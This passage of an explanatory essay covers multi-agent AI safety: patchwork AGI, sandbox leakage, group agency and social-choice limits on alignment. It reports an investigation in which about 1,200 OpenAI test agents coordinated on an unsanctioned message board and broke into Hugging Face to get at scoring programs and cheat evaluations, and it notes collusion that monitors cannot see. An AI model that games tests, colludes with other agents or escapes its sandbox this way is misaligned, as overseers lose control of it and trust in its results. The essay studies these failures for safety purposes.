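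A breaker designed for cascades would also do nothing about a network that acquired new skills slowly over two years. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues propose separate limits on capability, which would quarantine agents or cap their resources. These limits require monitors to recognise dangerous capabilities.

### The cost of insulation

The agents would work in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts their contact with the outside world. If its designers sealed it completely, the agents couldn't do much harm, but B couldn't read this morning's filings and nobody would get a report. Tomašev and colleagues favour a permeable sandbox, in which overseers define, monitor and control every channel in or out. The remaining difficulty, which they call the leakage problem, is that the agents must affect the world to be valuable, and every channel that lets them do so can also let harm out.

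Adding channels to the financial network can make it both more useful and more dangerous. With permission to read the web, it can write a current report, but it can also pick up hidden instructions. If D may trade on the report's conclusions, the network might earn far more, but it might also set off a crash. The owners could have a person approve every trade, but at one minute per trade, 100,000 trades a day would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. Tomašev and colleagues expect human approval to be necessary for important decisions but possibly inadequate, because a capable network could overwhelm or manipulate the people giving it.

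Sandboxes can also have unintended communication channels. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with narrow, well-defined uses and learning which designs work. This is sensible, but an owner who can run agents on the open internet has little reason to move them into a slower, more closely monitored market unless customers or the law require it.

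### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

A patchwork AGI could emerge without anyone announcing it or knowing they had helped create it. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that does tasks none of its members can do alone, a rise in the agents' collective abilities, and stable, dense sub-networks of agents that keep working together. They are especially concerned about sudden rises in collective ability that come with closer coordination and a growing stock of resources.

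Investigators could give a task to each agent separately and then to the network, to see whether only the network can do it. Many harmless combinations would pass this test. For example, a search engine and a calculator can together answer questions that neither could answer alone. A patchwork AGI would differ in the range of such tasks, which would have to cover most of the mental work that people do.

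Growth in ability is ambiguous too, because the reports would also improve if A's owner simply replaced its model with a better one. To tell whether the network itself contributed, the investigators would have to keep the members fixed and see whether the group still improved as they learned to work together.

The density of a sub-network is the share of possible pairs of agents that deal with each other. Twenty agents form 190 pairs. If they all deal with one another, the density is 100%. If one orchestrator hires nineteen specialists who never contact each other, only 19 pairs are active and the density is 10%. The financial report network has this shape if B, C and D send everything through A. A monitor should therefore look for hubs as well as dense groups. If it looked only for dense groups, it could miss a very capable network with an orchestrator at its centre, and flag twenty delivery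 agents that all exchange arrival times with one another.

Stability is hard to observe when owners delete, copy and restart agents, and agents create helpers of their own. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. That would make the network easier to track, at least inside the regulated market.

### Single models since December 2025

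The paper by Tomašev and colleagues relied on models with time horizons of under three hours. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over five times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

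An analyst might need a day for the financial report, so one agent could now plausibly do the whole job. This isn't certain, because METR's tasks are mainly in software, and a model that succeeds half the time is not yet a dependable analyst. A long time horizon also doesn't imply a wide range of skills. Still, the report no longer obviously requires a network, so anyone who expects general intelligence to appear in a network first needs a better example.

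There was already a theoretical reason to expect this. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after Drexler's report, still accepts much of his picture but argues that it overlooked foundation models. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating 100 tasks separately costs $100 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost only $1.099 trillion. Whoever pays for the first task also gets the general model, so there may be no long period in which the economy has many specialized systems but no general one. In a post four years after his report, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler thought that his abstract model still fitted quite well, although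 language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

The same critic thinks the one remaining reason to specialise is that large general models are expensive to run. A company might adapt a general model to translation and then shrink it until it was just good enough. It probably wouldn't do this to a model that ran the company, because that job benefits from very wide knowledge.

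Falling computing prices weaken this reason, because they make reliability matter more than price. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another report from Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that applied equally to both ways of producing the financial report, the single model would cost 50 cents after a year and the network 7.5 cents. The network would still be much cheaper in relative terms, but it would save the customer only 42.5 cents per report, so the single model would be the better choice whenever a mistake cost more than about $5, instead of $20. After another year, that threshold would fall to about $1.25.

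This favours the single model only while it is more reliable than the network. If each of the four agents improved to 98%, the network would succeed 92% of the time, making it both cheaper and more reliable than the single model at 90%. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that more advanced models may need much more computing power, in which case the leading models wouldn't get cheaper at the same rate.

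### Copies or specialists

*From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026, examines what might follow AGI. It defines *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything. The system would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on one problem. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get there, which could happen in parallel. Developers could build larger models, find new methods, have AI improve AI research, or combine many AGI agents into a collective. Franklin worked on both this report and the earlier *Distributional AGI Safety*, but each member of the collective in this report is already general, whereas the earlier paper describes narrow agents that become general by working together.

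Such members could be copies of one another. A perfect copy of an AI system keeps everything the original has learned, so the owner of one good AI analyst could have a million within hours. Copies can also share information far faster than people can. A human company with 10,000 workers and ten people under each manager needs about four levels of hierarchy, whereas an AI chief executive might talk to every worker directly. Genewein and colleagues think a collective could also be a market of very diverse specialists, and they don't predict which form will prevail.

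Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to people working in parallel and to people with different skills achieving things together that a uniform group couldn't. If a mix of skills helps AI systems in the same way, a team of specialists has an advantage over a team of copies, which would favour the patchwork hypothesis. But Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical language models can gain from working together.

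Some arithmetic shows what evidence would help. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems on its first try, and 20 copies then attempt each one. Assume that their attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a correct answer. If every problem has a 10% chance of being solved on each attempt, at least one copy succeeds on

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of them. But the 10% could also be an average. The model might have a 20% chance on half the problems and no chance at all on the rest. Twenty copies would then solve only about 49%, and a million copies could never solve more than half. A specialist with the missing skill could raise that ceiling. Solving problems on which every member fails every time would therefore be much better evidence of a real patchwork than a higher score.

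Even this evidence can mislead, because copies can divide up a job that is too big for any one of them. No single copy may be able to read 50,000 filings before the stock market opens, but a thousand copies could read 50 each. To test for this, researchers could give one member as much time and memory as it can use. If that member still can't finish the job, the group supplied a skill rather than just speed.

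A more direct experiment would give equal budgets to one model that works for longer, many copies of that model, and a team of specialists. The experimenters could then replace each specialist with a copy of the best general model, giving it the same tools and permissions. If the team did just as well, the specialists had differed only in their tools and permissions.

The network would still matter if that were the result. Suppose C works for the company in the financial report and is the only agent allowed to read its unpublished accounts. A more intelligent agent without that permission can't replace C. Tomašev and colleagues mention affordances alongside skills from the start, and better models weaken the point about affordances least. Hospitals, banks and governments will go on restricting who can see their records and use their equipment, so even identical models may have to deal with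 each other to get things done.

Progress in single models could also stall. Genewein and colleagues discuss an *abstraction barrier*, the possibility that models trained on human concepts can't form new ones from raw data. If that kept individual models near human level, larger and better-organised groups of them might still go far beyond it.

The hypothesis looks weaker in its original form, in which general intelligence first appears among narrow agents with complementary skills. A version with very capable general agents that have different tools and permissions has held up better. Whether to call that version a patchwork is partly a matter of taste, since its agents would all be the same kind of system.

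### Defending against a network of copies

Much of the proposed defence doesn't depend on whether the agents are specialists. A market full of copies of the same agent can also crash, so it also needs circuit breakers and liability rules. But some of the other measures would work better or worse if the agents were copies.

Baseline safety would matter more if the agents were copies of one model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that a flaw in a base model may carry over to systems throughout the economy, although having only a few developers also makes AI easier to control. Tomašev and colleagues already require every agent in the market to be aligned individually. With copies, one developer's training would largely determine whether all of them met that requirement.

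Reputation would need a different design. Under the proposed system, an agent that breaks the rules can lose its identity and its bond. If a thousand copies of it are still trading, they will probably behave the same way in the same circumstances, so overseers should treat its misconduct as evidence about all of them. To do this, they would need the market's directory to record which model each agent runs on as well as who owns it.

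Monitoring might become harder if general intelligence arises from a network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible dealings between agents more easily than the hidden workings of one mind. But they acknowledge that agents can also collude without communicating, by responding to the same prices. Copies of the same agent might not even need to learn from each other's moves. A thousand copies could read the same filing, reach the same conclusion and sell the same shares in the same second. An automatic circuit breaker would halt trading, but investigators would find no messages between the sellers.

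## When a collective of AI systems counts as an agent

A thousand copies of an agent can all sell the same shares at once without acting together. Other collectives do act together, and a few may be *group agents*, meaning that the group itself has representations and goals and acts on them. People already talk about companies, courts and states this way. If a collective of AI systems is a group agent, checking every member may not be enough to learn what the group will try to do.

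### Three conditions for agency

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a well-known account in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. In their view, a group is an agent in its own right if it has

- *representational states*, which encode how things are;
- *motivational states*, which encode how it would like things to be;
- a capacity to process these states and act on them.

The members don't have to share the group's beliefs or goals. A company can aim to open a hundred shops while most of its staff only want their wages.

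List applied this account to AI in a 2021 paper. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), List thinks agency can exist in biological, social and electronic "hardware", so a company and a computer program could both be agents. He also thinks suitably organised companies really are agents, because social scientists couldn't make sense of their behaviour without describing them as pursuing goals. A collective of AI systems would combine the two cases, since it has a social organisation and electronic members.

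Velasquez, a critic of corporate agency whom Fourie discusses, replies that actions always originate in a group's members. He accepts that people can speak of a group *as if* it had intentions, but he thinks only individual people literally have them, because only they have conscious minds. This contrast is less useful for AI, where the members may not be conscious either. If they aren't, Velasquez would have to say that neither the agents nor the group intended anything, and look for the people responsible instead.

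### Three agents and a cake

Suppose a bakery has three AI agents decide whether to recall a cake. The bakery should recall it if nuts got into the mix (P) and the boxes carried an old label that doesn't mention nuts (Q). The agents have read the same records but disagree about them.

| | Nuts got in (P) | Old label (Q) | Recall (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
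| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't, because the majority accepts both reasons for a recall and rejects the recall itself. This is called the *discursive dilemma*. Only four combinations of answers to the three questions are consistent, and each contradicts the majority on at least one question.

| The group's answers to P, Q and recall | Where it overrules the majority |
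|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | On the recall |
| Yes, no, no | On the label |
| No, yes, no | On the nuts |
| No, no, no | On the nuts and the label |

If the group voted only on the recall, it would have no view on the other questions and couldn't tell a customer with an allergy whether the cake contained nuts. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. If a rule treats all members equally and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, it can't guarantee complete and consistent answers for every combination of votes.

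Suppose the bakery's rule is to vote on P and Q and then deduce from the results whether to recall the cake. The group recalls the cake, although two of its three agents oppose a recall. Someone who had asked each agent about the recall would have predicted the opposite. The decision follows from the agents' votes and the rule, so an inspector would need to know both to predict it.

The rule also gives agents a reason to lie. Agent B thinks a recall would waste money, and it can prevent one by saying that no nuts got in.

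How often the dilemma occurs depends on how much the agents differ. If all three answered P and Q by tossing coins, six of the 64 equally likely combinations of votes (about 9%) would produce it. Three copies that always agreed would never produce it. A team of specialists is therefore more likely than a team of copies to reach a conclusion that most of its members reject.

### A test based on prediction

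List and Pettit's conditions are hard to apply to a network of AI agents because nobody knows in advance where to look for the group's beliefs. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) starts from behaviour instead. Under its three-step test, a group counts as an agent when treating it as a single rational agent correctly predicts what it does, even after someone changes its circumstances.

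1. *Build a detailed causal model of the group.* It contains variables for what each member does and what happens as a result. Each of these has a second variable for the rule that governs it, such as a member's policy. A member is an agent if it always responds to the other rules with a policy that maximises its expected score on some utility function.
2. *Build a simpler model in which one decision-maker replaces several.* A translation τ converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. A second translation, ω, does the same for interventions, which are deliberate changes to the rules.
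3. *Check that the models agree after every intervention y that ω covers:*

distribution of τ(V) in the detailed model after y = distribution of V\* in the simple model after ω(y).

Here V stands for the detailed model's variables and V\* for the simple model's. If either model has several stable outcomes, the two models must have the same ones. The group is a collective agent if the models agree and the single decision-maker in the simple model is an agent.

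A rock would count as an agent that is indifferent to everything, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour would change in at least some circumstances.

Their main example is the *actor-critic* design, which is common in reinforcement learning. Suppose a newspaper's software has two parts. The critic predicts how many people will subscribe after seeing each headline, and its only goal is accuracy. The actor picks the headline with the highest prediction. Headline A gets 20% of visitors to read the article and headline B gets 70%. Of those who read it, 9% subscribe, compared with 1% of the others. The critic's predictions are

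- A: 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.6%
- B: 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 1% = 6.6%

so the actor picks B. Now suppose the article becomes so bad that nobody who reads it subscribes. The predictions fall to 0.8% for A and 0.3% for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted subscriptions would have made the same choices, and would do so whatever the percentages were. The pair is therefore a collective agent with the goal of getting subscriptions, which is neither part's own goal.

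This solves a puzzle about incentives. By a standard test, neither part alone has any incentive to affect whether people read the article, although the system as a whole obviously does. Kenton and co-authors (2023) had suggested treating such a system as one agent but hadn't justified it.

Sharing a goal isn't enough to make a group an agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, and 1 point if both choose 0. Otherwise, they get nothing. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. Modeling the pair as a single agent then predicts the wrong choices, so the pair doesn't count as an agent. It does count as one if each member assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because then both choose 1. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how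 its members reason about each other.

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured degrees of collective agency in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When countries adopted the median vote, the prediction error was 89% lower than if they had assumed that nothing would change. It was 95% lower under a scheme that pays citizens to report their preferences honestly, but 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

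The last result is hard to interpret. Each dictator pursues a goal consistently, so the country behaves like an agent once somebody knows who the dictator is. The prediction fails largely because nobody can foresee which dictator the random draw will pick, and less because the country lacks goals.

The test also needs a causal model of the members, and nobody has a good one for a thousand language-model agents. It describes groups that have settled into stable behaviour, not groups that are still learning. Real groups will pass only approximately, and the acceptable error depends on the purpose. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only as a future application, but they can already rule out collective agency in one simple case. Subject to technical assumptions, a group is at most a trivial agent if no member's policy would ever respond to a change in the others or the environment.

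### Markets that look like agents

Markets often produce results that nobody planned, such as the flash crash of 2010. One way to distinguish such a market from a group with a goal is to block the process that produces the result and see whether the group finds another way to produce it. If an exchange stops trading, the crash stops, because nothing in the market is looking for another way to lower prices. A cartel, by contrast, may look for a new method of collusion when a regulator blocks the old one.

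A market that works well is harder to classify. Suppose four buyers would pay up to $10, $8, $6 and $4 for a lamp, and four sellers want at least $3, $5, $7 and $9. At a price of $6.50, two lamps are sold and the traders gain $10 in total. A planner maximising that gain would arrange the same two sales. If a tax added $4 to every seller's costs, the market and the planner would both make only one sale. By the predictive test, the market could therefore count as an agent that maximises the traders' total gain. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets as groups that people might see as agents even though the members want different things.

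List and Pettit's conditions seem to exclude this market, because no trader, record or rule represents the total gain as something to achieve. For alignment, this is a reason to require more than predictive success before calling a system an agent. A government can tax or ban lamps, but it can't find the market's goal and correct it. Critch's production web is similar, since competition keeps the process going no matter who carries out each step.

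### The message board of July 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a security test, and roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many had received tasks that flaws in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

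An agent started the main board by asking for ideas. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived, and the founder gave it a file of notes. This successor became a key coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted these assignments often delegated parts to others. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to the successor.

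The agents also made rules under which shared resources had owners and agents could announce a hold or veto a plan. When one owner stopped responding and its file disappeared, a teammate checked what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file after nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the rules less carefully. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none did. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began publishing keys for digital signatures.

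METR could read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, many of which gave several reasons for joining. Almost all (97) wanted access to the program that would score their tests, or information about it. Most (89) hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent's assignment or a division of labour influenced 25, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. An AI system classified the reasons, and METR had no time to check the results in detail.

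One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part, but refusals were rare.

### Was the group an agent?

The board gave the agents something like a shared set of beliefs. They thought the scoring program would read records of their work and fail any agent that had obtained an answer in a forbidden way. The founder passed this belief on to its successor, and it guided several large projects. The belief was false, since OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and could simply have submitted them.

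The agents could also act together. Over 90% of the 533 agents using the board before the attack quickly joined in. METR thinks the agents achieved things that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

It is harder to say whether the group had a goal of its own. Each agent with an impossible task wanted to fool the scoring program anyway, so its own goal explains much of what it did for the others. The best evidence of a group goal comes from agents that risked their own tests to get information for the rest. One wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." But many of these agents were close to the end of their budgets or thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. The agent that invented one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting, because the experiment might have spoiled its test.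 Another agent agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left, though it thought its own chances might be close to zero.

Press accounts describe the agents differently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) presents them as an organisation with a sprawling hierarchy. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes a collective that put group objectives ahead of individual goals. By contrast, Forward Future's *OpenAI accidentally created a machine institution* compares the board to a private chat among employees willing to break the rules. It notes that agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes deleted files that others needed.

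Messiness alone doesn't settle whether a collective counts as an agent, because companies also duplicate work and lose files. Text beside a repost of an essay from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, suggests a simpler explanation, that each system was trying very hard to complete its task and communicating helped. This fits most of the agents' stated reasons, but it is less consistent with cases where agents accepted some disadvantage to help others.

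The agents may also have behaved alike because about 95% of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model. An OpenAI researcher noted that agents had also learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR relied on AI systems to read most of the material and warns that those systems' summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations better than the records can. Researchers could give some agents a private and legitimate way to pass their own tests. If the agents were only pursuing their own success, they should use it and leave. If they also had a group goal, some should stay to finish the group's projects. Until someone tries this, the most defensible description is a weak group agent that lasted a few days. It had shared beliefs and could act on them, but its goals were only partly distinct from its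 members' goals.

### What it would mean to align a group agent

An inspector who examined only the agents' instructions would have found nothing wrong. The instructions were to solve their tasks in one specific way, with a warning that other approaches would fail. The group's aims appeared in the assignments coordinators posted. Similarly, an inspector at the bakery would need to examine both what each agent favours and what the voting rule leads the group to do.

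The philosopher Peter French located a company's intentions in its *internal decision structure*, which is its organisational chart and its rules for making decisions. The message board had a rough version of this structure in its assignments, owners and vetoes. It also stored notes that outlasted individual agents, and deleting one agent would have left both the structure and the notes in place.

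Deleting the store may not solve the problem either. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the software that agents had been using for an earlier board, erasing their messages. Two days later, agents in newly launched tests were running new boards. Researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. The problem therefore came partly from the models, so OpenAI would have to change how it trains them as well as monitor where they can write.

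Correction also requires someone who knows the group exists and can change its plans. OpenAI could stop the agents, but the hold and veto rules were for the agents' own use, and no person took part. The rules could still help. One agent considered emailing a researcher for access to data, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the board to consent or veto. METR reports that ethical constraints stopped the plan. A company could build on these rules by giving a human overseer a veto that every agent must obey, though an agent that ignores its instructions might ignore the veto too.

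A court may not have to decide whether the group was an agent to assign liability, because OpenAI ran all the agents and is the obvious company to hold responsible. A commentator quoted by SC Media UK similarly says nobody would blame an AI race car for crashing if somebody had pointed it downhill without brakes. However, Fourie observes that nobody has yet attributed the unauthorised actions in recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to the companies or to individual developers. He thinks existing forms of responsibility may be enough in many cases but not all.

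Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency. A company can own property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court, even though philosophers disagree about whether it can be morally guilty. He raises the possibility of extending legal agency to individual AI systems, and lawmakers could in principle extend it to collectives too. But a collective with no money can't pay damages. A bond like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose would provide some money, though only if somebody had registered the agents before they met. Making the collective the only defendant would also let the agents' owners avoid responsibility by having the agents cause harm as a group.

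The hardest cases would involve agents from many companies. If ten companies each owned 120 of the 1,200 agents and a court divided the damages equally, a company whose agents only read the messages would pay as much as one whose agent coordinated the attack. To divide the damages more fairly, the court would need to know which agents gave the assignments and which carried them out. METR could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them because OpenAI held nearly all the relevant records and agreed to share them, but ten companies facing a lawsuit might not be as willing to share theirs.

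## Whether humanity can have a coherent will

For a few days, the agents on OpenAI's message board may have formed a group with goals of its own. Treating humanity as the principal similarly requires eight billion people to have collective wishes that are consistent enough for an AI system to follow or violate. Each of the bakery's three agents was consistent, but their majority view was contradictory. The same can happen when people rank policies.

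### Three voters and three AI policies

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose a policy for the most advanced AI models. Companies could release them for anyone to download, sell access under a government licence, or stop building them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Open release | Licences | Halt |
| Ben | Licences | Halt | Open release |
| Chloe | Halt | Open release | Licences |

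Chloe would prefer that nobody had these models, but if somebody must, she would rather everyone had them than only a few companies.

Ana and Chloe prefer open release to licences, Ana and Ben prefer licences to a halt, and Ben and Chloe prefer a halt to open release. Whichever policy the group adopts, two of the three prefer the same alternative. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the 18th-century French mathematician who studied such cases. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) illustrates it with the same pattern of rankings.

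The group could still decide by voting between two policies and then between the winner and the third, but the outcome depends on the order. If the first vote is between open release and licences, open release wins and then loses to a halt. Starting with licences against a halt leads to open release, and starting with a halt against open release leads to licences. Whoever sets the order can choose the outcome and truthfully report that a majority voted for it.

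### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group. Such a rule should meet five conditions:

- *Any rankings*: it works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- *Consistency*: the group's ranking covers every pair of options and never goes in a circle.
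- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- *Independence*: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose preferences the group follows whatever everyone else wants.

No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails only the consistency condition. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes proofs that Arrow's theorem is formally a generalisation of the voting paradox.

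So the theorem rules out a method that always works and takes only rankings as input. It doesn't show that any actual group lacks a consistent ranking, and it doesn't cover methods that also consider how much people care. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes that nobody can coherently define society's best interest in a fair, consistent and non-dictatorial way. It does accept that people's welfare can rise without such a definition.

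The economist Amartya Sen found a related conflict involving rights. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies his result, along with Arrow's theorem, to training AI on human feedback. Suppose only Paul, only Lena, or nobody will use a companion chatbot. Paul disapproves of chatbots and would most like nobody to use it, but he would rather use it himself than see Lena do so. Lena thinks it would do Paul good, so she would most like him to use it, and she would rather use it herself than have nobody use it. If each has the right to decide about their own use, Paul's decision puts "nobody" above "Paul", and Lena's puts "Lena" above "nobody". But both of them prefer "Paul" to "Lena", so each option loses to another. Sen proved that a rule that handles any preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee such rights to at most one person.

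### How often majorities go in circles

Real elections seldom produce cycles. Of the 1,079 elections in the database behind *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023), only 18 lacked a group of candidates, equal in number to the seats, who would each have beaten every candidate outside the group head-to-head. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the elections had one option that beat every other, although only 37% did when people ranked cities. Small groups lack such an option more often than large ones, according to *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018). These results are fairly reassuring for a worldwide referendum with three options.

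An AI system chooses among far more options than that. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study people who rank a model's possible answers partly at random. With at least three people, the probability of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. It also becomes unlikely that any answer beats all the others.

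Real opinions are less random than this, since almost everyone prefers a sensible answer to gibberish. A cycle among the 400th-best answers also does little harm. These results give good reason to doubt that humanity has a complete ranking of everything an AI might do, but much less reason to doubt that it has a preference on one large question.

### What training does with disagreement

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers turn people's comparisons of answers into a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, and then train the AI to get high scores. Scores can't put answer A above B, B above C, and C above A, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model can represent what majorities prefer only if those preferences contain no such cycles.

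Even without a cycle, the scores may not match what most people want. The standard method effectively counts how many pairwise comparisons each option wins. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first, although three of the five people like blue best. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, would make blue beat red by three to two, so the method violates independence.

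Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that such a model, when learned from human feedback, can violate unanimity by ranking B above A when every person prefers A. It can also fail to follow the majority's ranking even when that ranking is consistent.

A simple case helps explain this. Suppose one person values kindness in an answer twice as much as detail.

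| Answer | Detail | Kindness | Her score (½ × detail + kindness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

She slightly prefers C to B. But if the reward model has a limited amount of weight to distribute, training puts nearly all of it on detail, because that makes the most difference to the two large comparisons, A against B and A against C. C then scores about −0.01 and falls below B. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use an example like this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* and explain that disagreement among people can limit the weights in a similar way.

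They also show that more flexible reward models, including small neural networks, don't guarantee that unanimity is respected. Evenly distributed comparisons restore that guarantee for the simple models under idealised conditions, but majority rankings can still go wrong. Other repairs look more promising. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects both unanimity and consistent majorities, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm with fewer violations than the standard method, even on data with cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and co-authors that the standard method does follow consistent majorities if only one person judges each comparison.

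A system violates unanimity only when it goes against a preference that everyone shares, so a violation can't be evidence that people want nothing in common. It is a reason to distrust a company that says its model reflects what people want because the model was trained on their judgements.

### Contradictions within one person

Großmann cites Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) as an application of social choice theory. But Eckersley sets Arrow's theorem aside because some of its constraints may not apply to AI. The paper relies instead on the work of the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who studied what makes one population better than another. The table illustrates one of Arrhenius's results, using a welfare scale on which a life at 3 is barely worth living.

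| Population | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|
| 1 billion people at 100 | |
| The same people at 101, plus 999 billion at 1 | Everyone gains, and the added lives are worth living |
| 1,000 billion people at 2 | Welfare is equal, and nearly everyone has more |
| 1,000 billion people at 3 | Everyone is better off |
| 1 billion people at 100 | Excellent lives matter more than any number of barely good ones |

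The fourth population is strictly better than the third, so the first is better than itself. If everyone accepted these four principles, they would agree completely and still have no consistent ranking for an AI to maximise.

Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open. At least two in the circle must stay open, because the remaining comparisons would settle a single gap. An AI could also assign a probability to each comparison. In a circle of *n* steps, some principle then has at least a 1/*n* chance of being violated, which is 25% here.

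The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave another reason for gaps. He thought values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) infers from this that no consistent scoring of outcomes could fully represent human values. Developers rarely look for such gaps. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), they generally give people no way to say that two answers can't be compared.

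### Wishes that change because of the AI

People also change their minds, sometimes under an AI's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see any, but seeing one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He would rate the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so three rounds would add up to +100. An AI that maximises the sum of these ratings will therefore convert him if it has more than two rounds.

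The AI could follow Bob's original wishes instead. This protects him here, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's wishes count. Each either encourages influence that the person might object to or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many settings. The numbers alone also aren't enough to identify bad influence, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and comes to love music.

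Großmann extends the problem to whole societies. He uses the term *performative target shift* for cases in which an AI system changes the values by which people later judge it. For example, years of dealing with AI agents might make people more willing to let these agents act on their own.

Influence could even make a group's wishes coherent. Suppose Chloe's chatbot keeps praising open models until she prefers open release to a halt. Open release now beats both other policies, which ends the cycle. The company that sells the chatbot could correctly say it supports what the majority wants. So an AI that looks for agreement among people also has to consider how they came to agree.

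### Aligned for whom, and at what cost

LaCroix doubts that alignment with everyone makes sense at all. Since a model can suit one principal and not another, and only to some degree, he wants people to ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to get there. He expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread into more areas of life and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow goal and few people have conflicting interests in it.

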